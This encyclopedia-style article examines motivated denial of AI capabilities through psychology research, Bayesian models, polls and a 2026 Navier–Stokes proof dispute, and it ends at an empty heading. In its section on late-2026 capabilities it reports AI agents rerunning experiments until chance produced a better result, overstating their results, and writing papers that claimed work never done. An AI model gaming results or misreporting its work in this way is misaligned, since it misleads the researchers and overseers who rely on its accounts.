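# Motivated Denial of AI Capabilities

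## What motivated denial is and what it is not

Motivated denial of AI capabilities is refusing to accept something an AI system has demonstrably done, or explaining it away, because accepting it would be unwelcome. The capability may threaten a person's livelihood, the standing of a profession, or the idea that humans are special. Psychologists call the general tendency motivated reasoning and have argued since the 1970s about how to tell it from ordinary error. The question matters for AI because much doubt about AI is sound, and someone with good reasons for doubt may say exactly the same thing as someone in motivated denial.

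### One proof and the ways of dismissing it

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer to each of seven questions, including whether a smooth flow can ever break down into infinite speeds. On September 8, 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents working together had answered this question by proving that the flow can break down under a smooth outside force. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

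A doubter could first respond to OpenAI's claim by saying "It did not happen", which was reasonable on the day of the announcement. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reported that OpenAI had made the announcement on a call with reporters, while the mathematicians in dispute with the company had published machine-checkable work. Two days later, De Domenico (2026), in *No, AI hasn’t officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet*, knew of the Lean version but still objected to the procedure, arguing that the company had skipped the basic standards of scientific communication. De Domenico agreed that the result was potentially historic if it survived scrutiny.

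Other people suspected a trick. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported that rumours about the proof's origins were going round among mathematicians before the announcement. OpenAI denied all of them. Such rumours bear on who deserves the credit and how much the agents did unaided, but not on whether the proof is correct.

Some people then replied that the proof does not count. The official problem has several versions, and OpenAI's agents settled the ones that permit an outside force. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quoted mathematicians who believed the 166-page manuscript was correct but got little from it.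 "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research. People who raise these objections are not denying a capability, because they accept that AI produced the proof and dispute only its value.

"It will not last" is a different sort of dismissal because it concerns the future, and one can reject a forecast while accepting every demonstration to date. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a related but careful argument. It compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks AI completes in real work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam still called the real abilities impressive.

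### Capability, belief and wish

A capability is something a tester can show that a system does under stated conditions, whatever goes on inside it. Any claim about a capability includes those conditions. OpenAI showed that a very large team of agents on an internal system can produce a proof of this difficulty, but not that the chatbot on someone's phone can. A person who has watched that chatbot get a page of algebra wrong has learned something true about the chatbot, which is a different system from the one OpenAI used.

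A capability belief is a person's estimate of what AI can do. It is separate from liking AI, trusting it or wanting people to use it. For example, the physicist Mano Singham (2026), in *AI generates a Navier-Stokes controversy*, complained about the vast amount of junk that AI produces and said in the same sentence that AI can unquestionably solve major problems in mathematics and science. Green (2026) argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that industry hype concentrates power in the AI industry and weakens democratic control, whether or not it is accurate. Green therefore wants organised resistance and thinks better technical education is the wrong remedy. Someone could join that resistance while believing that AI works very well.

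Most later work on motivated reasoning starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990). The social psychologist Ziva Kunda defined motivation as any wish or preference that concerns the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and she distinguished two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and uses the methods that seem most appropriate, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer and uses the methods most likely to produce it.

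The second process is mostly invisible to the person going through it. In Kunda's example, a student who wants to believe in future academic success recalls past successes more readily than failures and builds a theory of why someone with their personality would do well in exams. Every memory may be accurate, but the search that produced them is biased. Because the student doesn't notice this bias, they keep what Kunda (borrowing the phrase) called an "illusion of objectivity". A translator who dreads being replaceable could likewise remember an absurd machine mistranslation from last spring but not the forty clean pages, and conclude from what feels like experience that AI can't do the job.

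Kunda also argued that people reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong enough. Applied to AI, this suggests that flat denial should get rarer as demonstrations get harder to dispute, and that motivated doubters should drift towards objections that no demonstration can settle, such as whether the achievement counts. The Navier–Stokes objections moved in roughly that direction, from "nobody has seen it" on September 8 to "wrong problem" two weeks later. This shift doesn't show whether the critics were motivated, because honest people would also ask what a proof is good for once they knew it existed.

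Critics raised this difficulty in the 1970s. They pointed out that every experiment supposed to show motivated reasoning could also be explained without motive. People might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions were more plausible, given what they already believed. Some theorists decided that no experiment could settle the matter. Kunda responded by studying the mechanism, drawing partly on experiments that raised the stakes of being wrong. For example, people who expected to justify their judgements to others were less swayed by first impressions, though in some of these experiments the warning helped only if it came before they saw the information.

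Kunda noted that wanting to be right reduces bias only in people who have a better method available, and that it sometimes makes judgement worse. People with no stake in the matter can therefore think hard about AI and still get it wrong.

Denial is motivated when a person rejects evidence because the conclusion is unwelcome, and would have accepted equally good evidence for a conclusion they welcomed or did not care about. Neither the tone of a remark nor the speaker's profession can establish this.

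### Turing's "heads in the sand"

The idea of motivated denial is older than the psychological research on it. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed the objections he expected to the claim that machines can think, and named the second "Heads in the Sand". The objection is that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." Turing remarked that people seldom put it this openly but that it affects most of those who think about the question at all, because we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He wrote that the argument was not substantial enough to need refuting and that consolation would be more appropriate.

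Turing offered no evidence for any of this, but a researcher could test his guess about intellectuals. People who quote the passage tend to leave out what he wrote a few pages later about a much more common objection, that a machine will never be able to do some particular thing, such as have a sense of humour or learn from experience. He attributed this objection to induction, not to wishful thinking. A person has seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines are like that. Turing thought the inference was largely unconscious, and mistaken because the sample was too small. He compared it to the way English children may decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

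### Other reasons for saying no

People still make the induction from weak machines that Turing described, and it may be the most serious alternative to explaining denial by motive, because AI changes so fast that honest experience goes out of date within months. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that on the hardest tier, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored under 10% in early 2026, and Fable 5, which the same company released later that year, scored 88%. Someone who tried Opus 4.5 in January, found it hopeless at research mathematics and said so in the autumn was reporting an accurate observation.

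Specialists can also underestimate AI capabilities. Ajeya Cotra forecasts AI progress and works at METR, a nonprofit that measures it. METR rates a model by its time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the model succeeds about half the time. In mid-January 2026 the best model managed about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March 5, a new model had reached roughly 12 hours (with very wide error bars, from 5.3 to 66), and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. It is hard to think of a motive for her underestimate, since her work is measuring these systems and she published the correction herself.

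Plain ignorance needs less comment. Many people have not heard of a given result, and nobody can deny what they have never come across.

Source distrust means discounting a report because the reporter gains from being believed, and much of the news about AI comes from companies that sell it. The discount is rational because an announcement of a triumph is very little evidence if the company would have made it either way. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two well-known critics of the industry, made this case in Gebru and Bender (2026), an opinion piece titled *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* ("Is 'Superintelligence' Near? Don't Be Fooled by AI Companies' Hype"). They wrote that the summer's mathematical results had turned out less novel than they looked, and that talk of runaway models lets companies shift their own responsibility onto their products. Source distrust is a reason to doubt a press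 release, but it gives very little reason to doubt a proof that a computer has checked line by line.

A person may also start from a sound sceptical prior, a well-founded expectation, before examining a claim, that claims of its type are probably false. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives some evidence for such a prior about AI-written papers. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for a follow-up to their own work, along with the conditions a paper on it must meet, and nine AI agents wrote fifteen papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. On those figures, a reader who assumed before opening an AI-written paper that it would fail such a check would be right about five times in six. By Bayes' rule,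 someone with a confident prior should barely change their mind because of a report they find hardly credible. The same prior would be a poor guide to a computer-checked proof, because the checker would reject a proof with a missing step, however well written it was.

Some disputes are about words. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Bender (2026) argued that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since it covers protein-folding software, chess programs and chatbots alike. Two people can agree about every output a system has produced and still disagree over whether it "reasons", because one means getting from premises to conclusions and the other means something that requires a mind. Turing found the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and expected usage to change enough by the end of the twentieth century that people could speak of thinking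 machines without expecting to be contradicted. Talking about capabilities avoids most of these disputes but leaves out what some people care about most.

These explanations do not rule out a motive. If Kunda is right, a wish influences belief through these same considerations, by making the old failure easier to remember or the company's interest easier to mention. A person's experience may be out of date because they had no reason to try a newer model or because they didn't want to, and a single remark is not enough to tell which.

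### What AI could and could not do in late 2026

Calling something denial requires knowing what AI has demonstrated. By the end of 2026, AI had solved major open problems in mathematics, the best known being Navier–Stokes, and could do long stretches of software work. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) put the best models at tasks that take a person about a working week, with the length doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows tenfold in a year, so an impression formed twelve months ago is too low by a factor of ten.

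The same models did much worse on tasks where they could not automatically check whether they were succeeding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the two best models had an average score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

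Inventing a new method was harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) described a test in which two models each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to find a new way to train language models. Their results were compared with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models had rerun near-identical experiments until they got a better result by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that already knew the human technique still did not match it. Owen and Bye nevertheless called progress exceptionally fast.

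Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on tiny or invented datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. A second run with a different model failed in nearly all the same ways. The sample is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been somewhat prejudiced.

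Findings like these also go out of date. In one of Epoch AI's tests, a model plays a board game ten times to see whether it learns from practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three recent models were the first to improve substantially. Until those models came out, "AI does not learn from practice" was a fair summary of that test, and anyone still repeating it may simply not have heard about the newer results.

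People also err in the opposite direction, by overestimating AI. One example is the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding because it talks like a person. It is named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users confided in it. Those who profit from AI overclaim too. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) disputes that remark.

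## How to tell motive from honest doubt

Someone who reads that an AI system has done a task, and still thinks the system probably can't do it, may be reasoning well. How much a report should change a reader's mind depends on what the reader believed beforehand and on how likely such a report would be if it were false, and honest people differ on both. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, lets us calculate how much disagreement those differences can produce even when nobody has a motive to deny the capability.

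### Four readers of one report

Let C stand for "the system can do the task" and R for a report that it succeeded. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(\neg C\mid R)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid \neg C)}$$

The left side is the odds that the system can do the task, once the reader has seen the report. It equals the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the system can do the task divided by its probability if the system can't.

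Suppose a trusting reader initially gives a 0.2 probability that the system can do the task, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader expects a success report with probability 0.8 if the system can do the task and 0.2 if it can't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. A success report therefore raises the odds to 4 to 4, which is a probability of 0.5.

A wary reader also starts at 0.2 but expects hype, and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the company would have reported success even if the system couldn't do the task. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 divided by 0.6, or about 1.33. The odds move only from 1:4 to 1:3, so this reader ends at 0.25. Both readers reason correctly but disagree about the company, and its record of past announcements might show which of them is closer to the truth.

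Motive enters in a model that the economist Michael Thaler uses. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, added a term for how attractive a belief is. The addition is easiest to see after taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(\neg C\mid R)} = \log\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} + \log\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid \neg C)} + \varphi\,[m(C)-m(\neg C)]$$

Here m(C) is how attractive it is to believe the system can do the task, m(¬C) is how attractive it is to believe it can't, and φ is the weight of these attractions in the person's reasoning. If φ is zero, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. Thaler wrote the model for beliefs about whether a news source is truthful, but it takes the same form for beliefs about AI.

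A translator who would much rather the system failed might have a motive term of −1. The translator starts with a probability of 0.2 that the system can do the task, and trusts the report as much as the trusting reader does. The translator's natural log odds are then −1.39 + 1.39 − 1 = −1, a probability of about 0.27. The motive has the same effect as a second report would if that report were 2.7 times as probable when the system can't do the task as when it can.

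| Reader | Belief before | Chance of the report if AI can | Chance of the report if AI can't | Motive term | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wary of hype | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Threatened translator | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Doubtful from the start | 0.084 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.27 |

Nobody who saw only the last column could pick out the translator, and more reports of the same kind wouldn't help. If the motive term applies afresh to each report, the translator will always agree with an unmotivated reader who puts the chance of a false success report at 0.54, and after two reports both will stand at 0.35. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* proves this more generally. In a natural model of belief with both accuracy and directional goals, every motivated reasoner has a "Fully Bayesian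 Equivalent", an unmotivated person who would hold identical beliefs after any evidence. So comparing how two groups react to the same news cannot reveal a motive. Nor can an innocent Bayesian explanation of somebody's doubt rule one out, which defenders of the doubters tend to forget.

The wary reader's doubt may still be motivated. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale Law School, places the motive inside the likelihood ratio, so that a person's wishes change how much weight they give to new evidence. Someone who wants AI to fail may arrive at the figure of 0.6 because they find it very easy to believe that a company would lie.

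Continued disbelief in a computer-checked proof is a better reason to suspect a motive than disbelief in a press release. Suppose the report is such a proof, and all the readers agree that a false one would get through only once in a thousand times. The likelihood ratio is 800, so the trusting reader goes from 0.2 to 0.995, and the translator, with the same motive term of −1, goes to 0.987. To stay at 0.25, the translator would need a motive term of about −6.4. However, a person who has never heard of proof checkers might sincerely think that they fail much more often.

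### Thaler's test

Thaler's experiment gets round the equivalence by sending people a message that gives them no clue to its own reliability. It has three steps.

1. Participants answer a factual question with their median guess, the number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. They have a financial incentive to guess well.
2. A computer picks one of two sources at random. True News always sends a correct message and Fake News always sends a wrong one. The participant sees only the message, which is either that the answer is greater than the guess or that it is less.
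3. Participants rate, on a scale from 0/10 to 10/10, how likely it is that the message came from True News. Here too they have an incentive to give their real opinion.

One of Thaler's questions asks what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive for at least five years. Someone who guesses 60 thinks the real figure is equally likely to be above or below that. If they then get the message "greater than", it came from True News if the real figure is above 60, and from Fake News if it is below. They consider these equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and they should still think the source is as likely to be True News as Fake News. The same goes for "less than". Because Thaler builds each message around the participant's own guess, this reasoning applies equally to an optimist who guessed 80 and a pessimist who guessed 20, so their different prior beliefs can't justify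 trusting the source more or less. A participant who still trusts the source more when its message is welcome is responding to something other than the evidence.

In *The Fake News Effect*, which covered subjects such as crime, climate change and gun laws, participants rated a message about nine percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their politics. Thaler then used the same design to find out which wishes bias people in this way, and reported the results in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020). The more than 1,500 participants trusted a message 5.3 points more if it favoured their party, and 8.5 points more if it told them they had done better on a task than they expected. But they gave no extra trust to news that was merely pleasant, such as a high survival rate for children with leukaemia or a fall in infant mortality. The estimate was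 precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the ones for politics and self-image.

That null result matters for AI because people often explain denial by saying the truth is too frightening. Turing's "Heads in the Sand" passage mentions both dread and pride in human superiority, and Thaler's findings fit pride much better than dread. But the findings do not cover every case, because none of the pleasant or unpleasant questions concerned participants' own income. A translator who fears losing work has a much more personal stake than someone answering a question about strangers.

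The design has weaknesses. It depends on the guess being a median, because a person who knowingly guessed low would have an honest reason to trust "greater than". The nine points are an average over many people and many questions, and one person's few ratings would be too noisy to show that their reasoning was motivated. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that people outside a laboratory rarely get such artificial information.

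A researcher could adapt the design to AI, as in this illustration with invented questions. Translators and accountants both guess two percentages that panels have published: the share of a set of contracts that an AI system translated without serious error, and the share of a set of tax returns that it completed correctly. For each guess, participants then get a message that the published figure is "greater than" or "less than" their guess, and they rate the message's source. A translator who has seen a lot of bad machine translation will guess low, perhaps 30, and then has no further reason to believe one message over the other. Distrust of the panel doesn't provide a reason either, because anyone who suspects it of leniency will already have raised their guess about its published score.

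Suppose translators were more likely to trust the "less than" result, which is less favorable to AI, when it concerned contracts, accountants were more likely to trust it when it concerned tax returns, and neither group leaned either way on the other's question. The most likely explanation would be the threat to their own profession. Employees with shares in the AI company might lean the opposite way, and the same experiment would detect that bias too.

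### The trouble with the older evidence

Much of the research that people cite as evidence of motivated reasoning uses cruder designs than Thaler's. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises the two most common. In Outcome Switching, researchers describe identical methods to all participants but tell half that the study reached a congenial conclusion and half that it reached an uncongenial one. In Party Cues, they present identical information but vary whether a friendly or a hostile source backs it. Tappin and colleagues argue that both manipulations change more than the motive, and that these other changes could produce the result.

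Suppose a researcher shows doctors a study comparing AI diagnoses with human ones, and the doctors rate its methods as worse when the AI wins. Their ratings could reflect wounded pride, but they could also reflect honest doubt. A doctor who has watched such tools fail for years has grounds to think that a study in which they win probably contains an error. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because changing the study's outcome changes both how welcome and how surprising it is to the doctors.

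Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, applied the same objection to research on American divisions over climate change. They argued that the evidence is equally consistent with a theory in which everyone is trying to be accurate but people disagree about which evidence is credible. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concluded that earlier work as a whole does not justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable.

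Ditto et al. (2019) defended the older work in a reply to critics of their review of partisan bias. They said that they had chosen the studies least open to a Bayesian explanation, and that most scientists and laypeople regard such studies as demonstrations of bias. The choice of studies helps their case, but the appeal to what most people think is weaker, since the dispute is over whether that common reading is a mistake.

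Little and Nunnari tried a different test, which uses realistic information. The order in which a Bayesian learns facts should not affect their final belief. But if a motive biases how people interpret facts, their final belief should depend on whether they acquire the motive before or after seeing the facts. In the first experiment, Americans read about ballot propositions and learned which party's politicians supported them, either before or after reading reasons for and against. The endorsements strongly influenced how people said they would vote, but the effect was no larger when the endorsements came first, so the experiment gave no sign of motivated processing.

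In the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. Order can affect beliefs for other reasons, such as the way people remember the beginning and end of a list, but changing the order had no effect in the first experiment. Little and Nunnari tentatively concluded that having to argue matters more than party membership. If this carries over to AI, the company's spokesperson or a columnist who has promised an editor a piece on why chatbots are overrated is a likelier case of motivated reasoning than a reader who simply has doubts.

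Even researchers who are confident that motivated reasoning exists are unsure about much of it. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, list three open questions: what triggers it, which mental processes it involves, and how anyone can show that a biased judgement came from a motive. They find it plausible that the risk grows with how central a belief is to a person's identity, but similar biases have also appeared in abstract learning tasks unrelated to the self. The evidence for selective memory is thinner than Kunda's example of the student suggests. A meta-analysis found that people remember information that fits their views only slightly better than information that doesn't, with large differences between studies. The evidence is clearest for how people evaluate information already in front of them.

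Hutmacher and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about what unbiased reasoning would be, a difficulty no experiment can remove. On one view, people hold their convictions for reasons, so they are right to expect flaws in evidence against them and to look harder for those flaws. On the other, a study's quality does not depend on who likes its result, so everyone should judge it by the same standard. Whether suspicion is justified depends largely on how a person came by the conviction. A programmer who tested several models carefully last month has good reason to doubt a surprising claim. A programmer who has avoided every model since 2024 because the subject is upsetting also has a prior, but wishful thinking may have biased it by influencing what evidence the programmer looked at, and sound Bayesian reasoning afterward will not remove that bias.

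### Signs that a motive is at work

In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan warns that charges of motivated thinking easily become circular, because the belief's usefulness is both the alleged motive and the evidence for it. He recommends identifying a concrete mechanism and showing that it operates. Four kinds of evidence come closest to showing such a mechanism in the denial of AI capabilities, but each has an innocent explanation that a researcher needs to rule out.

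The best evidence comes from changing the threat and nothing else. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that a test of motive can succeed only if the experimenter manipulates the motive, and argues that nobody had yet done so cleanly. A researcher might randomly choose half of a group of illustrators to read that their profession's standing is in danger, give the rest a neutral text, and show everyone the same report of what an image generator can do. Random assignment makes prior beliefs equal on average, so if the threatened half believed the report less, that would point to motive. But the threatening text must not carry news about AI. Telling illustrators that studios plan to replace them also tells them that studios think the software works. That should raise an honest reader's estimate of the software, so a lower estimate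 would be especially strong evidence of motive. Experiments on identity threat follow this general plan.

Blinding people to a study's results keeps them from judging its methods by whether they like the results. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto in which participants first said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study, some knowing its results and some not. Both prior belief and desire contributed to the bias in their judgements. For AI, sceptics and enthusiasts could grade the design of a test before they learn whether the machine passed. A simpler variant, in which people rate the same work with and without an AI label, needs more caution because the label can be informative. After the trial in which most AI-written papers failed an integrity check, a reader might reasonably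 mark down a scientific paper on learning that an AI wrote it.

When people are paid for accuracy, saying what they would like to be true can lose them money. If a lawyer insists that AI can't draft a usable contract but bets the other way when real money depends on an independent test, he was insisting at least partly for show. Hutmacher and colleagues cite several studies in which incentives and reminders to be accurate reduced motivated reasoning to some extent. But pay also makes people think harder, which corrects ordinary carelessness, so a more accurate answer doesn't prove that the earlier one was motivated. An unchanged answer doesn't rule out motivated reasoning either. Thaler's participants had money at stake when they rated the messages and still leaned towards the ones they liked, so they presumably believed what they said.

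Double standards are the easiest sign to look for outside a laboratory. Hutmacher and colleagues give a political example, from work by Effron and colleagues, in which people compare a politician they dislike with how politicians should behave, but compare one they like with how other politicians actually behave. People apply a similar double standard to AI when they judge a system against a flawless expert but judge human colleagues against other humans. A manager may be doing this if they reject a system because it gets one invoice in fifty wrong, but have never asked how many the accounts department gets wrong.

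There can be good reasons for holding people and AI systems to separate standards. Copies of one system may all make the same mistake at once, and a person who passes a medical exam can probably do many things the exam doesn't test, while a program that passes may not be able to. A double standard becomes suspicious when the person applying it can't give such a reason, or drops the reason as soon as someone answers it. Writing the standard down before the test also helps, because people don't reliably remember what they asked for.

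### A motive does not refute an argument

Suppose a researcher did all this and found that a certain radiologist doubts AI mainly for fear of losing status. The radiologist now says that a celebrated study is worthless because it tested the software on some of the scans used to train it. If that is true, the study has a serious flaw, and it would have the same flaw if a shareholder in the software company had pointed it out. Rejecting the objection because of the radiologist's motive would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. C. S. Lewis mocked a common version that he called "Bulverism", in which someone assumes that an opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining how the opponent came to hold the mistaken view.

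Motive does matter when a claim rests on testimony alone. If the radiologist says only "I've used these tools for years and they miss things", a listener can't check the claim and has to decide how far to trust the speaker. The listener should then consider the radiologist's fear of losing status when weighing the claim as evidence, just as they would consider a company's interest in sales. Once the radiologist produces the list of duplicated scans, the listener can check it, and the fear no longer matters much.

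A motivated critic can be unusually useful. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss one account of motivated reasoning in which people accept welcome information quickly and examine unwelcome information much more closely. Someone who dreads a result may therefore read an appendix that people who liked the result skipped, and find a real error there. Such a critic probably won't look as hard for errors in the studies where the AI lost, so a reader who wants a balanced view has to check those separately.

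## What the public believes AI can do

Judging whether the public's doubts about AI are motivated, or even mistaken, requires knowing what people believe AI can do. Pollsters often ask instead whether people fear AI, approve of it or want governments to regulate it, but a few polls from 2025 and 2026 measure beliefs about its capabilities. These polls suggest that Americans are divided about what AI can do and often unsure.

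### AI compared with people

From July 16 to 20, 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Of these, 33% said better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. The margin of error was about four points, so neither side had a clear lead.

The 29% who answered "worse" may include people who don't underrate AI's abilities. A respondent who believes that no machine thinks at all, however good its output, would presumably also answer "worse", and no demonstration contradicts that belief about minds.

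Many respondents may not have had a settled estimate of how well AI thinks. The share who put AI above the average high school student exceeded the share who put it below by 27 points, and for toddlers the gap was 45 points. For adults, the gap was small and varied little with whom YouGov named. It was four points for the average person, two for the average computer programmer and one for the average college professor. People with a definite estimate should be more likely to put AI above the average person than above a professor, unless they believe professors are no cleverer than anyone else.

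Partisanship also affected the answers. Respondents put AI above Democrats by 13 points and above Republicans by 15, which is hard to reconcile with its four-point lead over the average person. Supporters of each party were much more likely to rank AI above the other party than above their own. About half put AI above Donald Trump, and a similar share put it above Joe Biden. These answers probably reflect opinions of the politicians more than estimates of AI.

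YouGov also asked people to compare AI with themselves, and more said AI was the better thinker than said it was the worse one. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 adults, found similar results for specific tasks. In picking stocks, 35% expected to do worse than a chatbot and 16% expected to do better. In predicting the winners of national elections, the figures were 25% and 21%. At least 30% were unsure about each task. If wounded pride shaped most people's view of AI, we would expect them to rate themselves higher. However, few people take much pride in picking stocks, so these questions would not detect pride in one's own work, such as a translator's pride in translating.

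Questions about particular jobs are easier to interpret than questions about thinking. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,122 adults how capable AI was at ten tasks "compared to people who do these things professionally", and how capable it would be in a decade. The table combines "much better" with "somewhat better", and "much worse" with "somewhat worse".

| Task | AI better now | About equal | AI worse now | Not sure | AI better in a decade |
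|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% | 57% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% | 44% |
| Scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% | 34% |
| Diagnosing illness | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% | 32% |
| Visual art | 20% | 24% | 42% | 14% | 28% |
| News articles | 17% | 21% | 46% | 14% | 27% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% | 23% |
| Customer service | 15% | 22% | 50% | 12% | 25% |
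| TV scripts | 14% | 19% | 48% | 18% | 19% |
| Therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 17% | 16% |

The 27% who said in August 2025 that AI was worse than professional programmers had a good case, and the 29% who ranked it above them may have been wrong. Five months after this poll, the best model METR had tested failed half of the software tasks that take a person about five hours. By late 2026, the best models had the same success rate on tasks that take about a working week, and "worse" had become much harder to defend. Someone who gave that answer in 2025 and never revisited it would have gone from roughly right to probably wrong.

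Public belief about AI's abilities seems to be changing. In both the August 2025 and the April 2026 polls, YouGov asked how often people thought they could tell AI's work from a human's, an indirect measure of how good they think the imitation is. The share who said "always" or "usually" fell from 33% to 25% for text and from 42% to 35% for video, and by five to seven points for photos, voices and music. Any one of the smaller drops could be chance, but all five shares fell. Part of the change came from more people answering "not sure".

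To count the people who underrate AI, a pollster needs to ask about something AI has already been shown to do. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics* (2026), it became clear around the middle of May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. On November 21, 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether AI "will be able to solve math problems that the best human mathematicians can't". Anyone who answered no was predicting that AI would never do something it had arguably done already. But a well-informed person could also answer no if they thought mathematicians would eventually have solved the same problems, because the question was about problems mathematicians can't solve, rather than ones they haven't solved. A better question would be whether AI has already solved a famous problem that had defeated mathematicians,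 with "I haven't heard" as an option to separate people who don't know from people who don't believe it.

Two days later, YouGov asked people in Britain whether human specialists or a specialist AI program would be better at spotting early breast cancer on a scan. This question was only about capability. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would want to read a scan if AI were proven more accurate. Since AI's greater accuracy was a premise of that question, the 14% who still wanted only a human were expressing a preference.

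### Trust and reliability

Trust is partly a belief about capability, but people also withhold it for other reasons. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of 2,002 adults, found that between 63% and 70% trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information at least somewhat, depending on the topic. When YouGov asked 1,099 Americans in spring 2026 how far they trusted AI to provide accurate information, 47% said a great deal or a fair amount and 45% said not much or not at all. The two surveys offered different answer options, so they can't show that the British are more trusting. Only 38% of the Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount to create original ideas. Some of the rest presumably think AI can't have original ideas, and others may think it takes its ideas from human authors.

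A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025 included more direct questions about capability. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reported that 49% agreed that generative AI systems can produce reliable content, while 26% disagreed. Only 26% agreed that the systems can tell true from false. Respondents had some evidence for their doubts, since 53% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real.

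### What people think happens inside a chatbot

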